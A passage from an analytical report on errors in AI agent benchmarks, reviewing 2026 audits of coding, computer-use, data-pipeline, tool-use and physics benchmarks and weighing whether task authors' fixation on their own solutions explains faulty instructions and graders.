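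The instruction and the grader can be mismatched without anyone being fixated on a solution. The person who reports a bug often doesn't know how to fix it, so they can't be leaving out a solution they take for granted. The developer may have considered several designs, and it is normal for developers to test a new function by name in their own project. The mismatch appears when a benchmark builder turns the report into an instruction and the project's tests into a grader, which neither the reporter nor the developer intended. The builder could still be at fault for not checking that the two match, but they could make that mistake without having settled on any solution.

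Later benchmark builders check for this problem. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) includes a checklist for deciding whether hidden tests are fair. It flags tests that require names, function signatures, error messages or output values that appear in the original patch but that an agent couldn't derive from the problem. It also flags patches that include changes unrelated to the issue when the tests require those changes. An agent that did everything the issue asked and nothing more would fail such tests.

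Developers sometimes choose a different solution from the one proposed in the issue. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to resolve issues with machine-checked proofs, describes a routine that produces thresholds for a classifier. The first threshold could exceed 1 even when the classifier's scores were probabilities. The issue suggests capping the thresholds at 1, but the hidden tests follow the change the maintainers made. *SWE-Proof* gives this as an example of a task for which any specification that covers what the tests check must reveal something beyond the public issue. Such tasks are a minority, but an agent can fail one by following the issue's suggestion.

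A grader may still favor the reference solution even if whoever wrote the grader never saw it. Gerek and colleagues had an agent write a checklist for each task from the issue and the old code, and had a language model score patches against it. The agent knew nothing about the reference patch except how many lines it changed, and was told to write criteria that any correct implementation could satisfy. Even so, among patches that passed the tests, those resembling the reference patch scored higher, especially on criteria about which files and functions to edit.

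There are at least two innocent explanations. Patches that resemble the reference might be better in ways the tests don't measure. Gerek and colleagues had tuned the agent's prompt using the benchmark's own test results, which could have biased the checklists toward the reference.

### When one reference solution is a fair standard

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Tessl, argues that tests taken from a code change depend on that change's structure, including which functions exist and what inputs they take. If an agent fixed the problem by redesigning those functions, the tests would measure whether it kept the old design rather than whether it fixed the problem. Such grading is therefore fair only if the task is so tightly specified that the agent "has no real choice but to make the same implementation decisions".

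They think real work rarely meets this condition. Developers ask agents to design interfaces, upgrade dependencies and choose between architectures, and each of these tasks has many good answers. They also point out that SWE-bench selects issues that someone filed clearly and resolved cleanly, so its tasks are tidier than most.

The argument is sound, but the condition is stricter than it needs to be. If a sorting function returns numbers in the wrong order, a test can call that function and check the result. Many different repairs would pass, and the task doesn't have to dictate any of them. The instruction must specify whatever the grader checks, unless the agent can work it out from the existing code. In the date example, naming safe_date in the issue or testing the export instead would have been enough.

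SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests, so a patch can pass without sharing a line with the original. It is misleading when Gorinova and colleagues describe such benchmarks as grading a solution by its "closeness" to the reference. They cite a study in which You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu found that 29.6% of the patches SWE-bench counted as successes behaved differently from the reference patch. Tests that are too strict about a function's name can therefore still check too little of what the program does.

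They accept that a reference solution is a reasonable standard when the answer could sensibly take only that form. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often that is true, and they give examples but no count.

The condition also applies to scientific benchmarks. ScienceAgentBench's instructions are deliberately short, so some of their gaps are intentional. This works well for the drug toxicity task, where the author's method hardly matters. It works badly when the grader requires the result of one particular analysis, because the instruction lets the agent choose a method but the agent fails if its choice differs from the author's.

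A benchmark builder can resolve this by accepting more answers or by specifying more of the method. *BixBench3* (2026) takes the second approach, giving agents the raw data from 20 published studies, a research objective, and guidance on methods drawn from each paper, then grading 138 outputs. Agents have to guess fewer of the researchers' choices, but the benchmark also reveals less about whether agents could have made good choices on their own.

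## How many recorded agent failures are errors in the benchmark

Researchers who recheck failed runs usually find some that should not count against the agent. In audits published in 2026, the share of such runs ranges from about 3% to about 94%. Much of this spread comes from how the auditors chose which failures to check and what they counted as a failure.

Many benchmark errors are unrelated to anchoring, an author's attachment to their own solution. Examples include a website that has gone offline, a machine with a missing file and a wrong sum in the answer key. Few auditors separate these errors from those caused by anchoring, so readers often have to estimate the share of each from the auditors' examples.

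### Coding tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that had already been screened for flaws. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and progress had slowed, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

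OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 (35.5%), the tests enforced details of one implementation and so rejected many working fixes. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. Another 26 (18.8%) had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had other flaws.

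One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. An issue asked for Pylint's diagram-drawing feature to read type hints, which are optional labels for the kind of data a program uses. The developer's fix added a function called get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue. The tests import this function by name, so a working fix without it fails, as with the invented safe_date test.

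One task from SymPy, an algebra library, has a wide test, meaning one that checks for behavior the task doesn't describe. SymPy's developers fixed three reported issues in one change. The benchmark includes the tests for all three, but its task description covers only one, a missing root in a certain kind of equation. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The Pylint task looks like anchoring, at least in its result, because one developer's choice of function became the only way to pass. The SymPy task does not look like anchoring, because the benchmark paired one issue with tests for three, and nobody overlooked another way of finding the root. The 49 problems with narrow tests are therefore the best candidates for anchoring, though some of the 26 with wide tests may also involve undocumented choices.

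The 82 faulty problems make up 59.4% of the problems audited and 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share of the full benchmark that is faulty could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI also audited that benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final decision, and this process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks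 were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The flaws were mostly of four types: overly strict tests, prompts that omit something the tests require, tests that check too little, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline chose in 4.1%. OpenAI had earlier called the prompts with omissions "wide tests", which placed the fault for the same conflict in the grader instead of the instruction.

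OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. As with SWE-bench's tests, this could have happened without anyone being fixated on a solution.

Agents can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. If the pipeline correctly flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. Memory might explain others, because public code can end up in a model's training data. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history.

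### Websites and desktop software

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, started from failed runs instead of suspicious tasks. They sampled 150 public runs from five benchmarks in which agents use websites or desktop programs by clicking and typing. Two language models labelled every run using its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people, who could not see the models' labels, then reviewed 104 runs, including all the runs on which the models disagreed.

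They concluded that 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were errors in the benchmark. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. Five more failures were unclear, which leaves 122 genuine agent failures.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
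| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader still marked the run as a failure. AssistantBench questions depend on the live web, which changes. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) from another. The task's author could not have prevented this by thinking of more solutions.

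OSWorld has both kinds of error. Its graders inspect the final state of the machine, and in eight runs they rejected a valid alternative solution, which is close to the error expected from an author fixated on one solution. But OSWorld also has a task about the battery percentage that no agent could complete, because the virtual machine had no battery data. Overall, fixation could explain at most the 16 valid results that graders rejected, and clumsy text matching may have caused some of those rejections.

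The samples for each benchmark are small. WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, but its true error rate could still be above 10%. People and models also found these runs hard to judge. Of the 104 that everyone reviewed, each group or model judged between 7.7% and 20.2% to be wrongly scored. Without screenshots, one model found eight valid results that the grader had rejected, down from 14, and the other found six, down from ten. An audit that relied on text logs might therefore miss many of the grader's mistakes.

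Agents can also fail because a task needs more time, memory or processing power than the machine provides. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an account of auditing Terminal-Bench, treats these cases separately from hidden requirements and overly strict tests. Among other remedies, it recommends allowing at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the grader use. This margin is sensible, though a valid method that needs twice the memory would still fail.

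### Data pipelines

A single audit can produce several very different percentages. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents copy data from many sources into a central store and then reshape it into specified tables. The tasks require 203 tables in total, often more than one per task, and a table passes only if its columns match the expected values.

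An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data successfully in 96 tasks, but in 81 of them it produced tables that failed the check. These tables had 660 mismatched columns in total. For each mismatched column, Claude Opus 4.5 looked for a database query that would reproduce the expected values. A data engineer then read every report and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

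The engineer blamed the benchmark for 218 of the 660 columns (33.0%). Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) had at least one such column, which shows how common defects are. But 55 of those 67 also contained a real agent error and would have failed anyway. The other 12 failed because of the benchmark alone, so 14.8% of the failures were undeserved.

Zanoli and colleagues repaired the grader and removed columns whose expected values they could not trust. The same agent's score rose from 46 of 203 tables (22.66%) to 66 (32.51%). Repairing the grader alone added 15 tables, and removing the columns alone added four.

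The 218 faulty columns fall into three groups. In 156, the grader rejected values that were equivalent to the expected ones. For example, in a column for each country's "GNP growth rate", the agent gave Aruba's as 0.0441, while the expected value was 4.41. All 178 values in the column differed from the expected ones only by this factor of 100. An author who had only seen their own output in percentages could easily overlook that a fraction is also correct. Other cases in the group, such as duplicate rows in the expected table, are ordinary errors.

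Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions. One column was for the number of matches a football team won in "the 2010 season". The agent chose the season that ended in 2010, but the author meant the one that began that year. The author seems not to have noticed the other reading, which would be an example of the curse of knowledge.

The last 30 columns had expected values that no reasonable query would produce. In one, the "most influential user" of a website was anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked 306th, while users with scores above 87,000 did not count. This is probably a plain mistake. Three engineers wrote their own queries for the 30 columns, and any two of them agreed on an average of only 57.8%, so Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns instead of correcting them. If anchoring or the curse of knowledge explained every column in the other two groups, which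 is unlikely, they would account for 188 of the 660, or 28.5%.

The team did not change the ambiguous descriptions, reasoning that agents should be able to handle unclear requests. They should, but a score can't show whether they can when they have no way to ask for clarification. *HiL-Bench* makes this argument about other benchmarks.

The audit may also have missed some false failures. Engineers looked at 15 columns that the repaired grader still rejected and judged seven of them equivalent to the expected answer. But the paper's statistics for these 15 columns are inconsistent, so this is fairly weak evidence.

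### Tool calls and the "1628" example

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) checked passes as well as failures. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of benchmarks that test whether agents can use software tools correctly. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). The disagreement rate was lowest for τ²-bench, at 11 of 112 runs, and highest for LiveMCPBench, at 29 of 95.

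The τ²-bench errors were eight false failures and three undeserved passes. In one of the false failures, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations would remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The grader failed the run because the final message did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling.

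The benchmark's expected answer, $1,628, was wrong. A rigid text check required it, but accepting more ways of writing the number would not have helped. Anchoring doesn't explain the case well either, unless the author calculated the total early on and never went back to it, and there is no evidence of that.

BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, provides better candidates. Its grader compares the final state of a simulated system with the expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that it sometimes failed agents over punctuation or irrelevant details. In those cases, the grader in effect accepted only the author's final state. They found 40 wrong verdicts in 200 runs, but that count includes every kind of error, so it doesn't measure how common this one is.

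In LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new grading criteria for each task on every run, then applies them. Over 23 complete runs of the same setup, the score ranged from 55 to 73 tasks out of 95. Some of that variation came from the agent, which also behaved differently each time, and the rest came from the judging. An author's fixed idea of the solution can't explain the variation in judging, because the criteria changed with each run.

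### Physics problems

The highest figure comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. They traced 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmarks' questions or reference solutions and another 95 to the grader. Only 19, or about 6%, were the models' mistakes.

For four of the six benchmarks, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong on every attempt. A strong model will usually solve a fair question at least once, so these questions were more likely than others to be faulty. The 94% figure therefore does not mean that 94% of all failures on physics benchmarks are caused by benchmark errors.

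Most of the grader errors came from two benchmarks with rule-based graders. In one problem, the agent's answer for the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader compares how expressions are written, so it gave the agent's answer no credit. Physicists know that a fraction can be written in more than one form, so the limits of the software are a better explanation than fixation.

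A question from the CritPt benchmark is closer to the curse of knowledge. It asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but doesn't state which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Someone who always works with one convention might not think to mention it. Ansari and colleagues count such omissions together with wrong reference solutions, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 194 were omissions.

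Correcting the benchmarks raised scores. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of them, and used the same grader throughout. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the team had dropped 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores come from rather different tests.

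*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of fault in its own benchmark, which contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. The best agent, which used GPT-6-Astra, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the team went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution matched the agent's, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The specialists' mistakes were factual, and they could have made them even if they had considered every alternative method.

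Two other questions left a convention unstated, and the team changed the answer key to accept the versions that agents had used. The one problem no agent solved, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, may be more relevant to fixation. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem's author had information the agent lacked, and that the solution plays on the wording of the question. They kept the problem because real research can involve imprecise data. An agent might reasonably fail it without being worse at physics.

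The specialists rechecked their solutions because the agent's were different. They would not have rechecked a wrong solution if the agent had given the same one. Most of the audits above checked only failures in this way, which can raise a score but never lower it.

### Weak tests that pass wrong solutions

A narrow test makes agents look worse than they are by checking something the task never required, while a weak test makes them look better by failing to check something the task did require.

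Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. They wrote new tests for parts of the code that the existing ones did not reach. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped from 78.80% to 62.20% and fell to fifth place.

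Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of an early agent's 251 patches were wrong but passed, and another in which an average of 7.8% of three systems' passing patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues searched harder for mistakes, which probably explains some of the difference. But if some of the new tests follow the reference patch too closely, they will have rejected valid solutions, and 19.78% is too high.

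METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as poor style, so this doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong. METR also points out that the agents could not respond to feedback as a human developer could.

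The leading agent in *SWE-ABS* lost the equivalent of 83 problems, and OpenAI found flaws in 82. These counts can't be subtracted from each other, because the 83 are passes by one agent and the 82 are problems that a different model found difficult. Repairing a flawed problem also does not guarantee that an agent will solve it. Even if the average stayed the same, some agents would gain and others would lose.

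Sometimes the grader barely checks the agent's work. In one of the undeserved τ²-bench passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning either order. The run passed because this left the database unchanged, which matched the expected result.

A much larger case involves τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen (2026) found that τ-bench's grader resets the database and runs the reference solution to determine the correct final state, but does not restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own program reads the result only once, so its scores are correct. Chen's program scored each run again after the session had ended. By then, the database held the reference solution's results, so the grader was comparing those results with themselves and would pass even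 an agent that did nothing except say goodbye.

The records showed a correct database in 4,194 of 4,320 runs, but when Chen replayed each agent's recorded actions on a clean copy, only 2,883 runs produced one. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The four agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points each, and the one that had ranked first dropped to third. A programming error, not fixation, had put the author's solution in place of the agent's.

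### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

*ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail, reports the lowest figure, attributing only 3.1% of 940 audited failures to faults in the testing software. But its researchers also examined 20 of the test environments by hand and found a wrong expected value or an unclear output format in six of them (30%). Some checks required exact spacing that the instruction never mentioned. Both figures can be right, because an agent in a faulty environment may happen to use the expected spacing, or may fail first for another reason.

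The other audits differ in at least as many ways.

| Audit | What the auditors examined | Share they found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of problems |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, with close review of 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% of tasks |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 failed runs | 15.3% of failures |
| Zanoli and colleagues | 660 mismatched columns in 81 failed tasks | 33.0% of columns, 82.7% of tasks |
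| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 496 runs, both passes and failures | 18.5% of verdicts |
| Ansari and colleagues | 308 apparent errors, many on questions the model always missed | 93.8% of errors |
| *ProbeAgent* | 940 failures | 3.1% of failures |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches from 30 agents | 19.78% of passes |

The last column of the table covers tasks, columns, failures and passes, so an average of it would not describe any of them. Weighting the average by sample size would not help, because the 660 columns would count more than four times as much as the 150 runs.

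Even two audits that both count failed runs can differ because of how good the agents are. Suppose that a share *d* of a benchmark's tasks are so faulty that every agent fails them, and that an agent solves a share *s* of the rest. The share of its failures that are the benchmark's fault is then

*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*))

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and the agent solves half of the others, about 10% of its failures are false. If it solves 95% of the others, about 51% are false, because it has fewer real failures but the same number of faulty tasks. This may partly explain why Ansari and colleagues, who tested a very strong model, found so many more false failures than Dong and colleagues, who took 93 of their 150 runs from a collection released in 2025.

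An old estimate of how many failures are caused by benchmark errors will tend to be too low for a better agent. On the data-pipeline benchmark, the agent got only two of the 203 tables right with an older model, and it made so many mistakes that repairing the benchmark would probably have changed little. With the newer model, the repairs raised the number of correct tables by 20.

A fair estimate for one benchmark would need a random sample of all its runs, including the passes, from agents that people currently use. Vaghasiya and colleagues come closest because they checked both pass and fail verdicts, but they tested only one model on each benchmark.

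## Whether fixation is what causes these errors

An audit can show that a task is faulty without showing why its author made the mistake. Fixation and the curse of knowledge could explain many benchmark errors, but so could a rushed annotator or a badly adapted program.

### The case for fixation

If task authors take their own choices for granted, they should tend to leave those choices out of the instruction. BIXBench fits this prediction well. According to Tu and colleagues' labels for the revisions, all 17 of the questions that experts revised had at least one unstated requirement.

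Subject experts also miss such errors. Nine of them reviewed ScienceAgentBench, and at least 12 defects remained. The experts hadn't written the reference programs, but they had seen them, which may be enough to cause fixation. The students in Camerer and colleagues' experiment had only read a company's earnings, but their guesses were still biased towards that figure.

Outside readers then found most of the defects. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 using only the benchmark's own files, and 11 when it could also see a program that an agent had written. Seeing the agent's program raised GPT-5.4's count from 7 to 10. Perhaps a second solution makes the author's choices easier to notice. The effect was less consistent on BIXBench, where the models received summaries of agents' work rather than full programs. With the summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 of the 24 issues to 16, while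 Opus fell from 13 to 8.

The models also read the reference program, so avoiding the author's solution doesn't explain their success. A simpler explanation is that they were prompted to trace the program line by line and compare it with the instruction.

### Sorting the 12 confirmed defects

Neither Tu and colleagues nor the team that repaired ScienceAgentBench sorted the defects by cause. The sorting in the last column below is this report's own and relies on short descriptions of each defect and its repair. "Fixation" in that column includes the curse of knowledge.

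| Task | Defect, according to Tu and colleagues | Repair, according to *D3-Gym* | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | *r* confused with *R*² | Corrected the statistic in the instruction | Slip |
| 12 | SMILES or drug names | Changed the instruction to drug names | Either |
| 21 | Wrong deforestation rate | Changed the reference program or its result | Slip |
| 26 | Singular or plural name | Revised the instruction | Either |
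| 29 | Wrong input file | Corrected the filename | Slip |
| 31 | Unspecified analysis method | Revised the instruction | Fixation |
| 32 | Wrong analysis grouping | Changed the reference program or its result | Slip |
| 34 | Infeasible requirement | Corrected the input filename | Slip |
| 35 | Unspecified output format | Corrected the input filename | Either |
| 67 | Wrong save path | Refined the description of the output's structure | Either |
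| 78 | Contaminated test data | Changed the reference program or its result | Slip |
| 92 | Mismatched column dimensions | Corrected the definitions of the matrix factors | Slip |

Only task 31 clearly fits fixation. Its author had analysed the data one way and didn't tell the agent which. Seven of the others look like slips or plain errors, because thinking of more methods would not have prevented mistakes such as a misspelled filename or a miscalculated deforestation rate.

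Whether fixation explains the remaining four depends on the details. In task 26, an author might switch between singular and plural because they know what they mean, or might just mistype. The two accounts of task 35 differ. An unspecified output format suggests fixation, while a wrong filename suggests a slip. The accounts of task 67 also differ. A wrong save path is probably a slip, but an author could easily forget to describe a table whose structure they had chosen themselves.

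So fixation might explain anywhere from one to five of the 12. Someone with access to the code could well classify a few tasks differently. The two teams also disagreed about where some faults were. For tasks 9, 12, 32 and 92, the benchmark's team repaired a different artifact from the one Tu and colleagues had blamed.

The sample may also understate fixation. The audit found these defects by comparing each task's files, which makes contradictions easy to spot. But if an author never thought of a second valid method, the instruction, solution and grader can be consistent even though the grader rejects that method. An auditor would have to think of the other method to notice the problem.

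Even if fixation caused all 12, it would account for few of the agents' failures on this benchmark. According to *D3-Gym*, the revised instructions raised the score of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 44.1% to 45.1%, or one more task out of 102. Codex, running GPT-5.2, gained two tasks.

### The 24 issues in BIXBench

BIXBench looks more favourable to the theory, since 21 of its 24 issues are unstated requirements. Tu and colleagues didn't divide these further, but their descriptions suggest the following groups.

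| What was wrong | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated analysis choice | 10 | How to correct for differences between batches of samples |
| Phrase with more than one meaning | 7 | Whether "sites" means distinct locations or rows of data |
| Unnamed software or database | 3 | Which program should calculate a score |
| Unstated number format | 1 | Decimal or percentage |
| Error in the reference solution | 3 | A gene wrongly classed as protein-coding |

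The 10 analysis choices are the best candidates for fixation. One question called for "KEGG enrichment", a test of whether certain genes are unusually common in known biological pathways. Some methods start from a short list of significant genes, and others rank all the genes. A biologist who always uses one type may think the phrase is clear.

The ambiguous phrases fit the curse of knowledge, but ordinary loose writing explains them about as well. One question asked for an "average density" across chromosomes. Suppose one chromosome has 10 sites in 10 million letters of DNA and another has 10 sites in 90 million. The density over both together is 0.2 sites per million letters, but the average of the two densities is about 0.56. Many people could write that question without noticing the ambiguity, even before working out an answer.

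The errors that the experts missed support the theory less. The audit produced 272 findings on BIXBench that didn't match any expert revision, counting repeats by different models. Tu and colleagues judged 24 of them to be strong possible inconsistencies, covering five separate problems. In one, the grader deletes a minus sign. In another, the accepted range of numbers is reversed. In a third, the question asks about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to be for a zebra finch. The other two are a filter that doesn't match the question and the removal of samples KL3 and WL3.

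The expert reviewers caught many unstated choices but missed a minus sign. If fixation had caused them to miss errors, as Tu and colleagues suggest it did for the two samples, they should have missed unstated choices more than anything else. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because a finding had to involve a concrete contradiction to count as strong, and disputes over defensible methods went into a separate group of 48 findings.

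### Why the audit's own counts are circular

The audit's defect counts can't confirm the theory, because the theory influenced how defects were classified. Tu and colleagues blame the instruction in unclear cases, and they justify this partly by appealing to solution fixation. They also prompt the model to expect vague instructions and to use the reference-solution category only for programs that are wrong whatever the instruction says.

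Suppose a reference solution uses an odd filter and the question doesn't mention filtering. A reader could reasonably blame either the filter or the question, but the audit will record the case as an incomplete instruction. After enough such cases, incomplete instructions will look like the main problem, and fixation will look like a good explanation.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn in *Auditing the Audit* that an audit's conclusions may result from implementation details that readers can't see. They studied a different kind of audit, in which researchers alter safety benchmarks and check how the results change, but the warning applies here too. Tu and colleagues published the relevant parts of their prompt, so readers can at least see the rule.

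The models can depart from what the prompt leads them to expect. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 put 32% of its BIXBench findings in the missing-requirements category, while Gemini 3.1 Pro put 77% there. Tu and colleagues also applied their method to ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from scratch. Of 114 likely findings, 88 concerned the environment or configuration, although the benchmark's maintainers have confirmed only some of the 114. How much the prompt still biases the models is unknown.

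Models can also correctly flag a task as faulty but misidentify the fault. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested models on defects that benchmark authors had acknowledged when updating their benchmarks. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points, compared with requiring the model to identify the right defect. A tally of the reasons models give is therefore weak evidence about defects, and even weaker evidence about the people who wrote the tasks.

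#### Whether the expert revisions escape the problem

A defender of the theory can rely on the experts instead of the models' counts. Phylo published its review in February 2026, two months before the audit paper, and its reviewers weren't following the audit's prompt. This is a good reply, but the two projects weren't fully separate. Besides the shared affiliations, the example code on the dataset's information page, *BixBench-Verified-50*, loads the questions from an account in the name of Yuanhao Qu, a corresponding author of the audit paper.

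Each of the 17 questions has an unstated requirement however one divides the revisions into issues, so the division Tu and colleagues chose doesn't matter much. Their labels are more of a concern. According to *BixBench-Verified-50*, the revisions included specifying tools or methods "based on the groundtruth", meaning that the reviewers looked at what the reference solution did and wrote it into the question. For 17 of the 21 unstated requirements, they did not change the expected answer.

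If experts fix a conflict between a question and its reference solution by adding the missing detail to the question, almost any conflict will look like an omission. A reviewer who thought 100 components was a strange choice for a principal component analysis could have changed the reference solution instead, and the same conflict would then count as a faulty solution. The experts' work shows that many questions allowed more than one answer, but it is weaker evidence that the questions, rather than the solutions, were at fault.

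*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) ranks both of these issue sets below fixes that maintainers made without seeing an audit. Such fixes would also be better evidence about causes, but they would need sorting. Four of the fixes in one set the paper uses were simple corrections to task resources or reference solutions, which fixation wouldn't particularly predict.

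### Other explanations

These errors may not need a psychological explanation. *AgentSuite*, another project on automated auditing, traces many benchmark errors to mismatches between connected parts of a task and makes no claim about what task authors were thinking. The four artifacts form six pairs, each of which must be consistent. If every pair had a 2% chance of conflicting, independently of the others, about 11% of tasks would contain a mismatch (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11). Twelve of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks, or about 12%, have confirmed defects. The 2% is invented, so the match proves nothing, but small, unrelated mistakes could produce this many faulty tasks.

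#### Haste and cost

Writing these tasks and their graders is slow. Chen and colleagues estimate that a trained annotator needs at least 2.5 to 3 hours to adapt the program for one task. Nine graduate students produced the first 110 tasks, which works out to roughly 30 hours or more each on programs alone. For *D3-Gym*, PhD students spent 175 hours writing and checking 50 grading scripts.

If haste causes these errors, they should appear in all four artifacts, and authors should catch many of their own mistakes when given more time. A fixated author could reread the task repeatedly and still find nothing wrong. Wrong filenames and save paths fit haste better than fixation.

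#### Copied code

An annotator who adapts a published program can keep a line that drops some of the data without noticing what the line does. The curse of knowledge can't explain that omission, because the annotator doesn't know the data is being dropped.

One could distinguish the curse of knowledge from copying by asking annotators why their program makes a particular choice. Annotators with the curse of knowledge should be able to answer at once, while those who copied the line would have to look it up. If copying is the cause, unstated choices should also be more common in code that the annotator left unchanged. Fixation might still play a part, since Jansson and Smith's participants also carried over features of an example without meaning to.

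#### Deliberate omissions

Some gaps are intentional, such as the details that Chen et al. and Phylo left for the agent to fill in. Authors who omit details on purpose should be able to list them when asked. But they can still misjudge what an expert would supply, and then the curse of knowledge is a good explanation.

#### Tests without a task author

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a mismatch between the instruction and the test in a task from the vuls project. The instruction told agents to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending, a step the instruction doesn't mention.

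If fixation on one's own solution were the main cause, benchmarks built from existing code changes should have fewer of these errors than benchmarks whose authors write everything themselves. OpenAI's audits found many such errors in benchmarks built from existing changes. However, nobody has compared the two kinds of benchmark using the same method, and someone who writes an instruction from another person's patch may fixate on that patch.

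#### Changing websites and facts

A task can be fair when its author writes it and become faulty later, as happened to AssistantBench when websites changed. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) studies a similar problem in five benchmarks of factual questions, whose recorded answers stay the same while the facts change. Errors of this kind should increase as a benchmark gets older, whereas errors caused by fixation are present from the start and are no more common in old tasks than in new ones.

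#### Disagreement among experts

Phylo points out that biologists can often analyse the same data in several valid ways. Its reviewers found questions where even a human expert couldn't be expected to reach the one accepted answer. In LatchBio's first round of checks, experts working from the prompt and data alone solved 94 of 159 problems, though some failures may reflect difficulty rather than disagreement.

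A fixated author should accept a second valid method once they see it, while an author who really disagrees will keep rejecting it. If the disagreement is real, outside experts should also disagree with each other, whether or not the author solved the problem before writing the instruction. Adding the author's method to the instruction would make the scoring fair in either case, but it would not settle which method is right.

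### An experiment on task authors

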